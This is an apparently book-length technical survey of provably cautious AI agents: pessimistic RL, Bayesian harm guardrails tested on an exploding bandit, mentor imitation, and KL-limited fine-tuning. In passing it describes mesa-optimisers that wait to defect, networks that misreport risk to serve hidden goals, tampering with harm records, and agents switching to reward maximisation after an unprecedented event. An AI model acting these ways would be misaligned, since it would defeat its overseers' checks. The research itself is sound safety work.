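An ideal agent could keep a full posterior over world-models, calculate the value of each complete plan in each model, and rank plans by the i-quantile of these values. With i = 1 − β, it would never be more pessimistic about a plan than Cohen and Hutter's agent, which uses the plan's worst value in a set of plausible models. Only models outside that set can give the plan a lower value, and their total weight is below 1 − β, so the quantile can't be lower than the worst value in the set.

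The quantile can be higher than the worst case over the plausible set, though. The delivery robot in the first section had four models, with weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the shortcut was worth nothing in the third. With β = 0.88, the plausible set includes the third model, so the shortcut's worst case is 0 and the robot takes the familiar route. The 12% quantile of the shortcut's value is 0.8, because the robot assigns only 10% probability to lower values, so a robot that uses the quantile takes the shortcut.

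The safety proof still works for this ideal agent if i is below δ times the doctored copy's prior weight. A plan whose next action causes the unprecedented event E is worth 0 in the copy, so its i-quantile is also 0 as long as the copy has at least a share i of the agent's belief. The rest of the proof is unchanged. With a prior weight of one in a million and a δ of 1%, i has to be below one in a hundred million. This is as pessimistic as β had to be, and far more pessimistic than a 5% or 1% quantile.

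Quantiles can preserve the guarantee in principle, but an agent loses it when it stores a separate distribution for each state and action, especially when it builds each estimate from the low quantile of the next state, as in the update above. Such an agent can be much too bold. Suppose a route crosses 20 tiles to reach a reward, and the agent believes that each tile has an independent 4% chance of being a deadly trap. On each tile, the possible trap doesn't affect the 5% quantile, because its probability is below 5%. The agent therefore passes the full value of the reward back along the route, tile by tile, and rates the route as if it had no traps. But the chance of at least one trap is 56%, so the 5% quantile for the whole route is 0. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.95 would also give the route a worst case of 0.

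The same procedure can make the agent much too timid. Suppose a different route has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of halving the value of everything after it. Because 10% is more than 5%, the agent's 5% quantile at each step includes the halving. The agent therefore multiplies the final reward by ½ ten times and values the route at about 0.001 of that reward. But the probability of three or more halvings is 7%, and the probability of four or more is only about 1.3%, so the 5% quantile for the whole route is an eighth of the final reward, more than 100 times the agent's estimate.

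Planning with a new worst model at each step also exaggerates the danger, as in the example with two doors. But its errors are always toward caution, which is why Cohen and Hutter's algorithm keeps its safety guarantee. Planning with a new quantile at each step can err in either direction, so lowering i slightly doesn't reliably make the agent safer by the amount the designer intended. In the route with 20 tiles, lowering i from 5% to 4.1% has no effect, but lowering it to 3.9% reduces the estimated value from the full reward to zero.

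### Evidence that a value can absorb

A distribution over values also handles evidence differently from a distribution over worlds. Suppose an agent has crossed a bridge 50 times with excellent results, getting a target of 1 each time. In the beta example, its 5% quantile for crossing is then about 0.94. Even its one-in-a-hundred-million quantile is about 0.70, so the agent has nearly ruled out that crossing is a bad idea.

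But perhaps each crossing weakens the bridge, and it will collapse on the 51st. A world-model can represent this, because its predictions can depend on the entire history. The doctored copy for the event "someone crosses for the 51st time" predicted the first 50 crossings as well as the truth did, so those crossings did not lower its weight relative to the truth's. A sufficiently pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's sense would therefore leave the 51st crossing to the mentor. The Q-learning agent's table has only one entry for crossing the bridge, so 50 good results count in favour of crossing again.

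This is not entirely the table's fault. The 52nd crossing is also unprecedented, as is the 53rd, and an agent that treats each one as a possible catastrophe may hardly ever cross by itself. Treating similar situations as the same lets an agent learn quickly enough to be useful. But in DistQL, the definition of a state determines which situations count as the same before the agent has learned anything. The builder could add the number of crossings to the state, but that requires guessing that it might matter, and the original agent was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

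*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimistic Value Priors* presents this milder caution as a potential advantage. Its method also starts with low value estimates and raises them only where past data support it, and it might be less aggressively conservative than a method that guards against the worst outcome consistent with the data. That is a reasonable aim when an overestimated value leads to a disappointing policy, but it is less reassuring when the designers care most about the worst outcome.

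### Which theorems still apply

None of Cohen and Hutter's theorems applies to DistQL as it stands. The safety theorem needs doctored copies, and the performance theorem needs posteriors over worlds and mentors that include the true world and the true mentor. So the declining number of queries, the reward above the mentor's and the absence of falls are empirical results from the gridworld. Cohen and Hutter suggested that tractable approximations might preserve their results in practice, and perhaps even in theory, but a theoretical guarantee would need a separate proof for each approximation.

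In a world with finitely many states, Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true values if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. The second condition conflicts with safe exploration, because a pessimistic agent succeeds by never trying some actions. Its estimates for those actions therefore stay wrong. This does no harm as long as they stay too low, but the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

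The closest relevant theory concerns agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Shi, Li and Wei (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-learning For Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of Q-learning that lowers its estimates for actions with little data. They work out how many records it needs to find a nearly optimal policy, and those records only have to cover the situations that a good policy would lead to. The mentor's demonstrations could serve as these records, so the result is a promising starting point. But an agent that learns from a fixed set can't ask for more help or cause a disaster while it learns, so the analysis doesn't limit the number of queries or the probability that the agent ever causes a disaster.

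### Beyond tables

Some of the team planned to continue after the camp with CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They wanted the agent to learn this without ever dropping the pole. The state consists of four continuous numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. Dividing each number into just 20 ranges would give 160,000 states, and the mentor would have to demonstrate a safe action separately in each one the agent reached.

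To avoid this, the team used gated linear networks to approximate Qᵢ. The developers of these networks included Joel Veness, who led the work on MC-AIXI-CTW, and Marcus Hutter. In an ordinary neural network, only the last layer produces the prediction, and training adjusts all the layers together. In a gated linear network, every unit predicts the final answer and learns from its own error. To make its prediction, a unit combines the previous layer's predictions using a set of weights selected by the input. For example, it might use different weights depending on whether the pole leans left or right. In the basic version, units combine probabilities through their log-odds, so a unit that gives predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 a weight of ½ each outputs about 0.62.

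Replacing the table with a network lets the agent apply what it learned in one state to similar states, but it removes the table's simplest protection. In a table, an unvisited state keeps its low initial value. A network estimates the value of an unfamiliar state using weights learned from other states. If it was trained only on poles that were within 5 degrees of upright and recovered easily, it may give a high value to a pole at 15 degrees that is about to fall. The agent would then have no reason to ask for help. So the network has to estimate how far a state is from those it was trained on, as well as predict values accurately.

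Evan Hubinger had a more basic doubt about scaling up. Hubinger recommended a $3,273 grant for Reber's work on the project and explained why in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021). Hubinger suspected that the 2020 guarantees would break in a fundamental way under deep learning, because designers can't control what kind of agent training produces just by choosing the data, environment and training objective. A network trained to give pessimistic estimates might contain something that pursues other goals. This isn't a concern for a table of 500 numbers, whose entries have no influence except through the update rule. The worry is real for networks, but a failure to recognise unfamiliar states could cause an accident well before hidden goals did. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies whether asking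 for help protects agents that have learned the wrong goal.

Cohen has tried a different way to measure unfamiliarity. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen called pessimistic reinforcement learning in practice "tricky" and mentioned using Gaussian processes for it. A Gaussian process predicts a value with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. If it predicts 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 5% quantile is about 0.72. Far from the data, the same prediction might have a standard deviation of 0.4, which would lower the quantile to about 0.14. A pessimistic agent needs this behaviour, but the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes 1,000 times as long. Cohen has developed a version that takes little more than ten times as long.

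In a later proposal, *Safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen again applies pessimism to whole world-models. An adversary tries to learn a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible, but the model must fit the agent's experience almost as well as the best available one. The agent trains inside this model. The allowed gap in fit sets the degree of pessimism, much as β did. For example, if the allowed gap is ten bits in total over the data, the adversary can use any model that made the data at least 1/1,024 as probable as the best model did.

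Such an adversary has to commit to one consistent account of the environment, so it avoids the errors that come from taking a quantile at every step. On the route with 20 possible traps, it could assume that one of them is real, as long as this fits the data well enough. But it would have to keep responding to the agent's current plan. If it placed a trap once and left it there, the agent could learn to avoid that tile and treat the other 19 as safe.

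## A bandit with a fatal outcome and a Bayesian safety check

The agents described so far have caution built into their planning or learning. Bengio and colleagues instead put it in a separate program, which they call a guardrail. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold C.

In the first version of their paper, Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One of the experts is right, but nobody knows which. If the correct expert expects harm and most of the others don't, a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct expert's. In practice, some world-models fit the data better than others, so the guardrail also needs a rule for how unlikely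 a model must be before its prediction can be ignored.

Each world-model must assign a probability of harm to any proposed action. In a gridworld, for example, this could be the sum, over all possible next states, of the probability of reaching that state times the probability that it is harmful. The harm doesn't have to affect the agent's reward, so the guardrail can block an action that floods the flat downstairs even if the action earns a high reward.

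This also simplifies the proof, because the true model already gives the right probability of harm and the guardrail doesn't need modified copies of it. But someone has to specify what counts as harm, which Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't require.

### Bounds for independent data

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like records from a process that nobody is steering. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and picks the model with the largest product. This is the cautious but plausible model, and its probability of harm serves as the bound:

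P(harm | true model, action) ≤ P(harm | cautious model, action).

Here is an invented example with three models.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The average prediction is 0.117. Model 2 has the largest product, so the bound is 0.30. If model 3 is true, this bound is too low.

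The inequality is guaranteed only once the true model has the largest posterior weight. The cautious model's product is then at least as large as the true model's, and its weight is no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. If model 1 is true and the weights move to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, model 1 has the largest product and the bound drops to 0.01, the true probability of harm.

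A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the true model's posterior weight tends to 1 with probability 1, provided that the class of models is finite or countable, the models are distinct, and the true model has positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues don't give a general rate of convergence. The rate depends on how much the models' predictions differ, and the designers can't tell from the data alone whether the true model already has the largest weight.

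### Bounds for data that depend on the agent

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws. The weight of the truth may then never approach 1, but by the supermartingale argument it stays above δ times its prior weight w forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by this minimum gives a weak bound:

P(harm | true model, action) ≤ the largest product / (δ × w).

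This bound is usually too loose to use. If the three models above started with equal weight and δ = 0.05, the division multiplies the largest product by 60, so a product of 0.06 gives a bound of 3.6 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. With 1,024 equally weighted models, the factor is 20,480, and the largest product would have to be below about five in a million to get a bound below 0.1.

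The stronger bound uses a set of plausible models instead. As with the imitating agent described earlier, a model is in the set if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier models. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(harm | true model, action) ≤ the highest probability of harm that any model in the set predicts.

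In the three-model example, the fractions are 1, 0.22 and 0.10. With α = 0.15, the set contains models 1 and 2 and the bound is 0.30. With α = 0.05, it contains all three and the bound is 0.50. The posterior weight now only determines whether a model is in the set, so a model in the set that predicts disaster is no longer discounted for having a low weight.

With probability 1 − δ, the estimates are high enough throughout the agent's life, but the risk of harm can still accumulate. If the guardrail allows actions with up to a 0.1% chance of harm, an agent that takes 1,000 such actions may have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. Cohen and Hutter's theorem, by contrast, limits the probability that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time.

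The stronger bound can also help against a form of tampering. Suppose one model predicts whether harm occurs, and another predicts whether the system records it. Their predictions match as long as the recording works, so their relative weight stays fixed, as with the truth and its doctored copy. With a small enough α, both probably stay in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first model, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

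### The exploding bandit

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Bengio and colleagues built one with ten arms and an explosion that ends the episode.

Each arm has ten binary features, which the agent knows. The agent has to infer a hidden vector of ten bits. An arm's average reward is the number of positions in which both the arm and the hidden vector have a 1. For example, if the arm has 1s in positions 2, 5 and 9 and the hidden vector has 1s in positions 5, 8 and 9, the average reward is 2. The actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The experiment draws the features and the hidden vector uniformly at random for each episode, which lasts at most 25 steps.

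The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold E. In the 2024 version, E was the average reward of the best arm in that episode, so pulling the best arm was fatal half the time. In the final version, published in 2025, E is an estimate of the best arm's average reward across episodes, about 4. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's pursuit of profit conflicts with safety.

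The agent ignores the danger, so any caution has to come from the guardrail. The agent picks each arm with a probability proportional to e^(expected reward / 2). If one arm's expected reward is 2 higher than another's, the agent chooses it about 2.7 times as often.

Exact Bayesian calculations are possible because there are only 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden vectors. Each starts with equal weight. When an arm yields a reward r, the agent multiplies each vector's weight by e^(−(r − m)²/2), where m is the arm's average reward under that vector, and then rescales the weights. If the reward is 3.2, a vector under which the average is 3 gains a factor of 11 over one under which it is 1. The probability of an explosion under each vector follows from the normal distribution. The guardrail can find the most cautious plausible vector by checking all 1,024. With 30 features, it would have to check more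 than a billion vectors for every decision.

The experiment compares four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm if its estimate exceeds C:

| Guardrail | Estimate of the probability of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Informed | The probability under the true hidden vector |
| Average | The average over all vectors, weighted by the posterior |
| Product | The probability under the vector with the largest product of weight and harm |
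| Plausible-set | The highest probability under any vector in the set defined by α |

The informed guardrail uses the hidden vector, which nobody would know in practice, to show what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge. The product guardrail uses the bound for independent data, which also assumes that all models are distinct. Neither assumption holds here, because the data are not independent and some vectors make identical predictions for all ten arms. If a guardrail blocks every arm, the episode ends.

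### Rewards and deaths

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and plotted the average reward and the deaths for several values of C.

- The informed guardrail had almost no deaths at small values of C but many at C = 0.1.
- The average guardrail had no deaths at small values of C. At larger ones it died often and generally collected less reward than the informed guardrail.
- The plausible-set guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1 it blocked little, and deaths were frequent. With α near 0 it blocked almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low, even with a larger C.
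- With middling values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the average one. It sometimes had less reward and more deaths, and sometimes the reverse.
- The product guardrail was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

The deaths under the informed guardrail come from accumulated risk, not from failed prediction. A 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of death. Suppose E is exactly 4 and someone pulls the same arm until it explodes or 25 steps have passed. The last column includes the reward from the fatal pull.

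| Average reward of the arm | Risk per pull | Risk over 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 3% | 25 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 38 |
| 3 | 16% | 99% | 19 |
| 4 | 50% | nearly 100% | 8 |

So taking some risk increases the reward, but taking too much reduces it. This matches the results for the plausible-set guardrail, where raising α increased the reward until, at C = 0.1, early deaths began to reduce it. If an explosion represented a real catastrophe, the designers would presumably prefer the arm with a reward of 1, even though it yields a third less.

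### Why the cautious guardrails block so much

The plausible-set guardrail is guaranteed with 95% probability never to underestimate the risk only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the start, all 1,024 vectors have equal weight, so with α this small the set contains all of them. The guardrail therefore has to allow for a hidden vector with a 1 wherever the arm has a 1. For an arm with five 1s, which is typical, that vector gives an average reward of 5 and, if E is 4, an 84% chance of an explosion.

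With C = 0.1, the guardrail can allow only arms with at most two features equal to 1. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies, so the episode ends before the first pull. The average guardrail estimates a risk of 8% or less for arms with up to four such features and allows them, so at least one arm qualifies in 99% of episodes. The product guardrail also starts with equal weights, so its cautious vector is the same worst case. This probably explains why it was so conservative.

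More data would reduce this caution, but the agent can't collect any if it isn't allowed to pull an arm. Even when the plausible-set guardrail allows an arm, pulling it gives information about only the one or two positions where that arm has a 1. Cohen and Hutter's agent would call its mentor at this point. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adding a mentor as a possible way to limit overcaution.

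A larger α avoids the problem but loses the guarantee. At α = 0.1, the set initially contains ten of the 1,024 equally likely vectors, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which ten. If those vectors are mostly zeros, nearly every arm looks safe.

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the plausible-set guardrail's estimate was above the true risk, over 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms uniformly and nothing stopped it. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024 × α, which falls below zero once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the actual frequency was far above this minimum, but the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous arms, and the estimate was usually too low for arms with a true risk of 50%. A high overall rate of overestimates therefore doesn't show that a guardrail is cautious about the most dangerous actions.

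### Why the average did so well

The average guardrail often matched a more pessimistic one, but this experiment favours averaging because the hidden vector is drawn from exactly the uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. Over many episodes, arms that the average guardrail rates at 2% therefore explode 2% of the time. With C = 0.001, the chance of an explosion in a whole episode is at most about 2.5%.

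The stronger pessimistic bound holds separately for every hidden vector, including unusual ones. If the hidden vector were all ones and E were 4, an arm with four matching features would have a true risk of 50%. At the start, the average guardrail would still estimate that risk at 8%, while the plausible-set guardrail with a sufficiently low α would estimate it at 50%. An experiment that drew most of its hidden vectors from near this extreme would show the benefits of pessimism much better than the current one, which mainly shows its drawbacks.

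### From an exact posterior to a learned one

The bandit's guardrails had an exact posterior, and its definition of harm was a single number. In a forum post about the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a co-author agreed that obtaining such a Bayesian oracle is the hard part and described the paper as "basically maths plus some toy experiments".

The paper proposes amortised inference, training a neural network to estimate the posterior so that each later query takes little computation. In the bandit, a programmer could simulate millions of episodes with known hidden vectors and train a network to predict the vector from the pulls and rewards. The network would not have to go through a list of vectors at each decision. Bengio argues that with more computing power, such estimates can approach the true posterior without more data. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) compares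 ways of training such networks across many kinds of probabilistic models but doesn't test them as guardrails.

Even with an accurate posterior, one would still have to search for a cautious model. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling models at a low "temperature" T, which favours the highest-scoring ones. One way is to sample each model in proportion to (weight × harm)^(1/T). In the three-model example, weight × harm is 0.06 for model 2 and 0.05 for model 3, so model 2 is drawn 1.2 times as often as model 3 at T = 1 and about six times as often at T = 0.1. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding the whole plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior, and a sample that misses one dangerous model can make the bound too low.

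The paper also names problems that don't arise in the bandit. A complete model of the real world would be too large to handle, so the guardrail would need bounds based on partial explanations, such as people's accounts of what could go wrong. It would have to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a statement that can be given a probability. It would also have to allow for its own errors, especially if the agent learns to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The agent couldn't do this in the bandit, because the calculations were exact and the agent never took the guardrail into account.

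The theorems also don't directly apply to neural networks with continuous parameters, because the theorems require a countable class. Any exact setting of continuous parameters usually has a prior weight of zero, as with the leaves of a context tree. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the bounds, describes the countability requirement and the assumption that the class contains the truth as the frontier for further research.

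### Scientist AI and other successors

The most direct successor is Scientist AI, a design associated with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal case for the design's central component, a neural network that estimates the posterior probability that statements in ordinary language are true. The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a website describes a chemical as harmless, the data record that the website made this claim, and the network has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

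The design addresses several of the earlier open problems. The network replaces the exact posterior, and it can assign a probability to "this action will injure someone" as it would to any other statement. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes relevant intermediate statements, and the system averages over them. This resembles the partial explanations that the earlier paper called for.

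The new guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, because harm might occur either way. It calculates the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), for each option and blocks the action if the log-odds for acting exceed those for abstaining by more than a set limit. If the probability of harm is 1% when the system acts and 0.1% when it abstains, the difference is about 2.3.

The network estimates a probability averaged over explanations, so this guardrail is closer to the average guardrail in the bandit than to the pessimistic ones. The safety argument also differs, because it concerns the danger that the trained network has hidden goals and misreports risks to achieve them. To cause serious harm this way, the network would have to underestimate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that few of the networks that training could produce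 would do this, and that training does not directly favour those few because it does not reward answers for their consequences.

For example, if a disaster required 20 particular underestimates and each happened independently with probability 10%, all 20 would happen with probability 10^(−20). Errors in a real network are unlikely to be independent, so the theorem relies on assumptions about the training process and about how rare dangerous networks are.

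The theorem excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety by the ideal posterior given the data, which may give a real danger too little probability. The 2024 bounds address part of this gap by guarding against cases where the evidence temporarily makes the true model look unlikely. The two results cover different risks, so the earlier bound wouldn't automatically apply to a system with an averaging guardrail.

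The 2026 paper sets out requirements for processing the training data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several co-authors work, plans to use Scientist AI to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. LawZero says this design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictions, but the designers still have to choose how much risk to allow. In the bandit, even the guardrail with perfect knowledge allowed many deaths at C = 0.1.

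A method from control engineering is closer to the plausible-set guardrail. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) uses control barrier functions, which restrict a controller's actions so that a physical system stays within a safe region. When the system's model is learned, the barrier condition must hold for every model in a credible set, much as the guardrail requires an action to be safe under every model in the plausible set. This guarantees that the system stays in the safe region with posterior probability at least 1 − η. If the posterior is wrong, the real probability may be lower.

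None of this work appears to repeat the exploding-bandit test with a learned posterior. The experiment would take fairly little compute, and comparing the network's estimates with the exact answer for 1,024 vectors would show how often it underestimates a risk. The most informative cases would be the arms with a 50% chance of exploding, especially if the agent had been trained to get its choices past the guardrail.

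## Imitating a mentor with finite sets of policies and with language models

The bandit's guardrails needed a definition of harm and a posterior over possible worlds. An agent that only copies its mentor needs neither. It doesn't have to know what counts as a disaster as long as it never does anything the mentor wouldn't do, and it can predict the mentor's choices without predicting the environment. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2021, whose query bound came up earlier, works this way and applies the pessimistic agent's idea to probabilities instead of values.

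### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator keeps every policy whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that policy and all likelier ones. It takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any kept policy gives it, and queries the mentor with the remaining probability. It updates the weights only after a query, because its own actions are not evidence about the mentor.

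Here is an invented example with two actions and three policies.

| Policy | Posterior weight | Probability of action 1 | Probability of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps only A and B. It takes action 1 with probability 0.6 and action 2 with probability 0.2, and it queries with the remaining 0.2. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, so the probability of action 1 drops to 0.1 and the query probability rises to 0.7. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the policies by weight, would take action 1 with probability about 0.74 whether or not C is on the list.

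A single answer can remove C. If the mentor picks action 1, C's weight falls to about 0.0014, which is too low to keep C even for α = 0.005. If the mentor picks action 2, C's weight rises to 0.034 and C stays.

Suppose A is the mentor's true policy. When the imitator keeps A and B, the total probability of action 2 is 0.2 from the imitator plus 0.2 × 0.2 from the mentor, or 0.24, compared with 0.2 for the mentor alone. When the imitator also keeps C, the total is 0.34, so the extra caution temporarily makes the behaviour less like the mentor's. In general, if the true policy is among those kept and θ is the query probability, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the mentor alone, so an action the mentor would never take has probability zero.

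### Bounds on queries and on unlikely events

The earlier bound on queries limits the expected sum of θ³ over all steps. This bound grows as 1/w⁴, where w is the prior weight of the true mentor policy. As before, δ is the acceptable probability that the imitator ever drops that policy.

The cubes come from how the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues first bound the total squared disagreement among the kept policies on the choices the imitator sees. Disagreement causes queries, which accounts for θ². The imitator sees the mentor's choice only when it queries, which adds another factor of θ.

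The imitator can make infinitely many queries even if the cubes of its query probabilities have a finite sum. For example, if the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and never stop querying.

The bound on unlikely events concerns anything that would happen with a small probability p within t steps if the mentor always acted. The imitator can make the event more likely by a factor of up to 1 + θ at each step, and these factors multiply. Cohen and colleagues combine this with the query bound, which we can call s. For very small p, the probability that the event happens while the true policy stays among those kept is at most roughly

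t² × s / (ln(1/p))³.

The result also requires the environment and the mentor to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With ten equally weighted policies, two actions and δ = 0.05, s is about 4 billion. To guarantee a probability below 1% over 1,000 steps, p would have to be below about 10^(−320,000). A cruder bound, which doubles p at every step because the factor 1 + θ is at most 2, gives the same guarantee for any p below about 10^(−303). The theorem's bound is tighter than this one only after about a trillion steps. The more useful guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator never causes anything that the mentor has no chance of causing.

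### Half a million policies and three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a small problem. The mentor works for a travel agency and describes suitable restaurants for three clients. Each description consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The imitator's list contains all 3^12 = 531,441 possible policies.

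A client quits once some other set of probabilities fits the record of recommendations more than 100 times as well as the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without a star.

With α = 10^(−14), the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. A client needs a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the mentor handled only about 4% of the requests. The theorem's bound for this problem, if all the policies start with equal weight, is about 2 × 10^50. At least in this case, the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of how much help the imitator needs.

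The low α still makes the imitator cautious for a long time. At step 1,000 of one run, the probabilities that the policies it kept assigned to one combination of features ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator used 0.11, although the policy that assigned it had less than a millionth of the posterior weight.

The problem suits the imitator well. The twelve features are independent, so a computer can store a separate posterior for each instead of going through half a million policies. The method also assumes that the list of policies contains the mentor's exact policy, which is true here. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption as one of the method's main weaknesses, along with the need to choose α without knowing w.

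### Policies that wait for the right moment

In a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the imitator as a defence against mesa-optimisers. These are learned programs with their own goals, which might predict the mentor perfectly until a false prediction serves those goals. As long as the imitator also keeps the mentor's true policy, such a program can make the imitator ask for help, but can't make it take an action that the mentor would never take.

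In the replies, Paul Christiano described a case that requires very many queries. Suppose there are N policies, of which one is right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong policies choose the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong policy differs from the rest. Every decision then splits the policies N − 1 to one, and the imitator can't tell whether the one that differs is right. It has to query the mentor on all N decisions, so the number of queries grows at least as fast as 1/w. Christiano guessed that w for a human mentor is probably below 2^(−10^14).

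Cohen conceded that the proven bound is even worse than 1/w, but said the case doesn't realistically describe how learning starts. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the wrong models with more prior weight than the true model would have predicted something else, so the true model's weight would grow exponentially at first. Once only competent policies are left, the number of queries depends on how much weight the treacherous policies have compared with the true one.

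Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that uses this ratio, for two actions and deterministic policies. If the treacherous policies have total prior weight at most m, the agent can safely take an action whenever the policies recommending it outweigh those recommending the other by more than m. It then needs about log₂(1/m) + m/w queries. With m = 1% and w = one in a million, that is about 10,000 queries instead of a million. Christiano accepted the calculation but thought m/w could well be 2^100 or more. He also expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, in which case running all its rivals too would multiply the computation by about m/w.

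### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

An imitator can't do much better than its mentor. Developers of language models therefore go a step further. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(agent, base) = Σ agent(a) × ln(agent(a) / base(a)),

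summed over the actions a and measured in units called nats. If the base model gives an action a probability of 1 in 22,000 and the agent always takes it, the divergence is 10 nats. If the base model gives the action a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite.

A limit on the divergence from the mentor would therefore rule out everything the mentor never does. But developers only have an imitation of the mentor, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on the divergence from a Bayesian imitation can fail to rule out those actions. Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button, but the imitation gives pressing it a 1% probability because it has too little data to rule that out. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitation and infinite divergence from the mentor.

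Their main theorem applies this to the universal mixture. For any mentor policy on the list, there is a copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E happens and then maximises the agent's reward. The copy's program is longer by the number of bits needed to describe E, the reward and a few technical details. If that is 30 bits, the copy has about a billionth of the original's weight. As with the pessimistic agent's doctored copies, no evidence from before E can change that ratio.

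The imitation must therefore assign a probability of at least one billionth to reward-maximising behaviour after E. An agent can imitate the mentor until E happens and then switch, for a total penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats. It incurs this penalty only once, however long it then goes on maximising reward. A Bayesian imitation averages over its models, so a strange copy lets the agent behave strangely, whereas the pessimistic agent takes the worst case over its models, so a strange copy can only make it more careful.

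More training data hardly helps, because the agent only needs a simple event that hasn't happened yet. After 900 million steps, for instance, "step one billion" hasn't happened yet and takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Other limits can be worse, such as a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 1%, an agent could cause a disaster 1% of the time even if the base policy perfectly copied a mentor who would never cause one.

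### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the agent controlled the teacher's words. After each student reply, a second model, DistilBERT, rated how positive the reply sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

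Mixtral also served as the base policy. The usual method applies a fixed penalty for divergence on each token, but the team couldn't find a penalty that worked. Either the agent found a strategy rewarding enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning anything. So they built a network that strictly caps the total divergence over an episode, at either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to collect much less reward.

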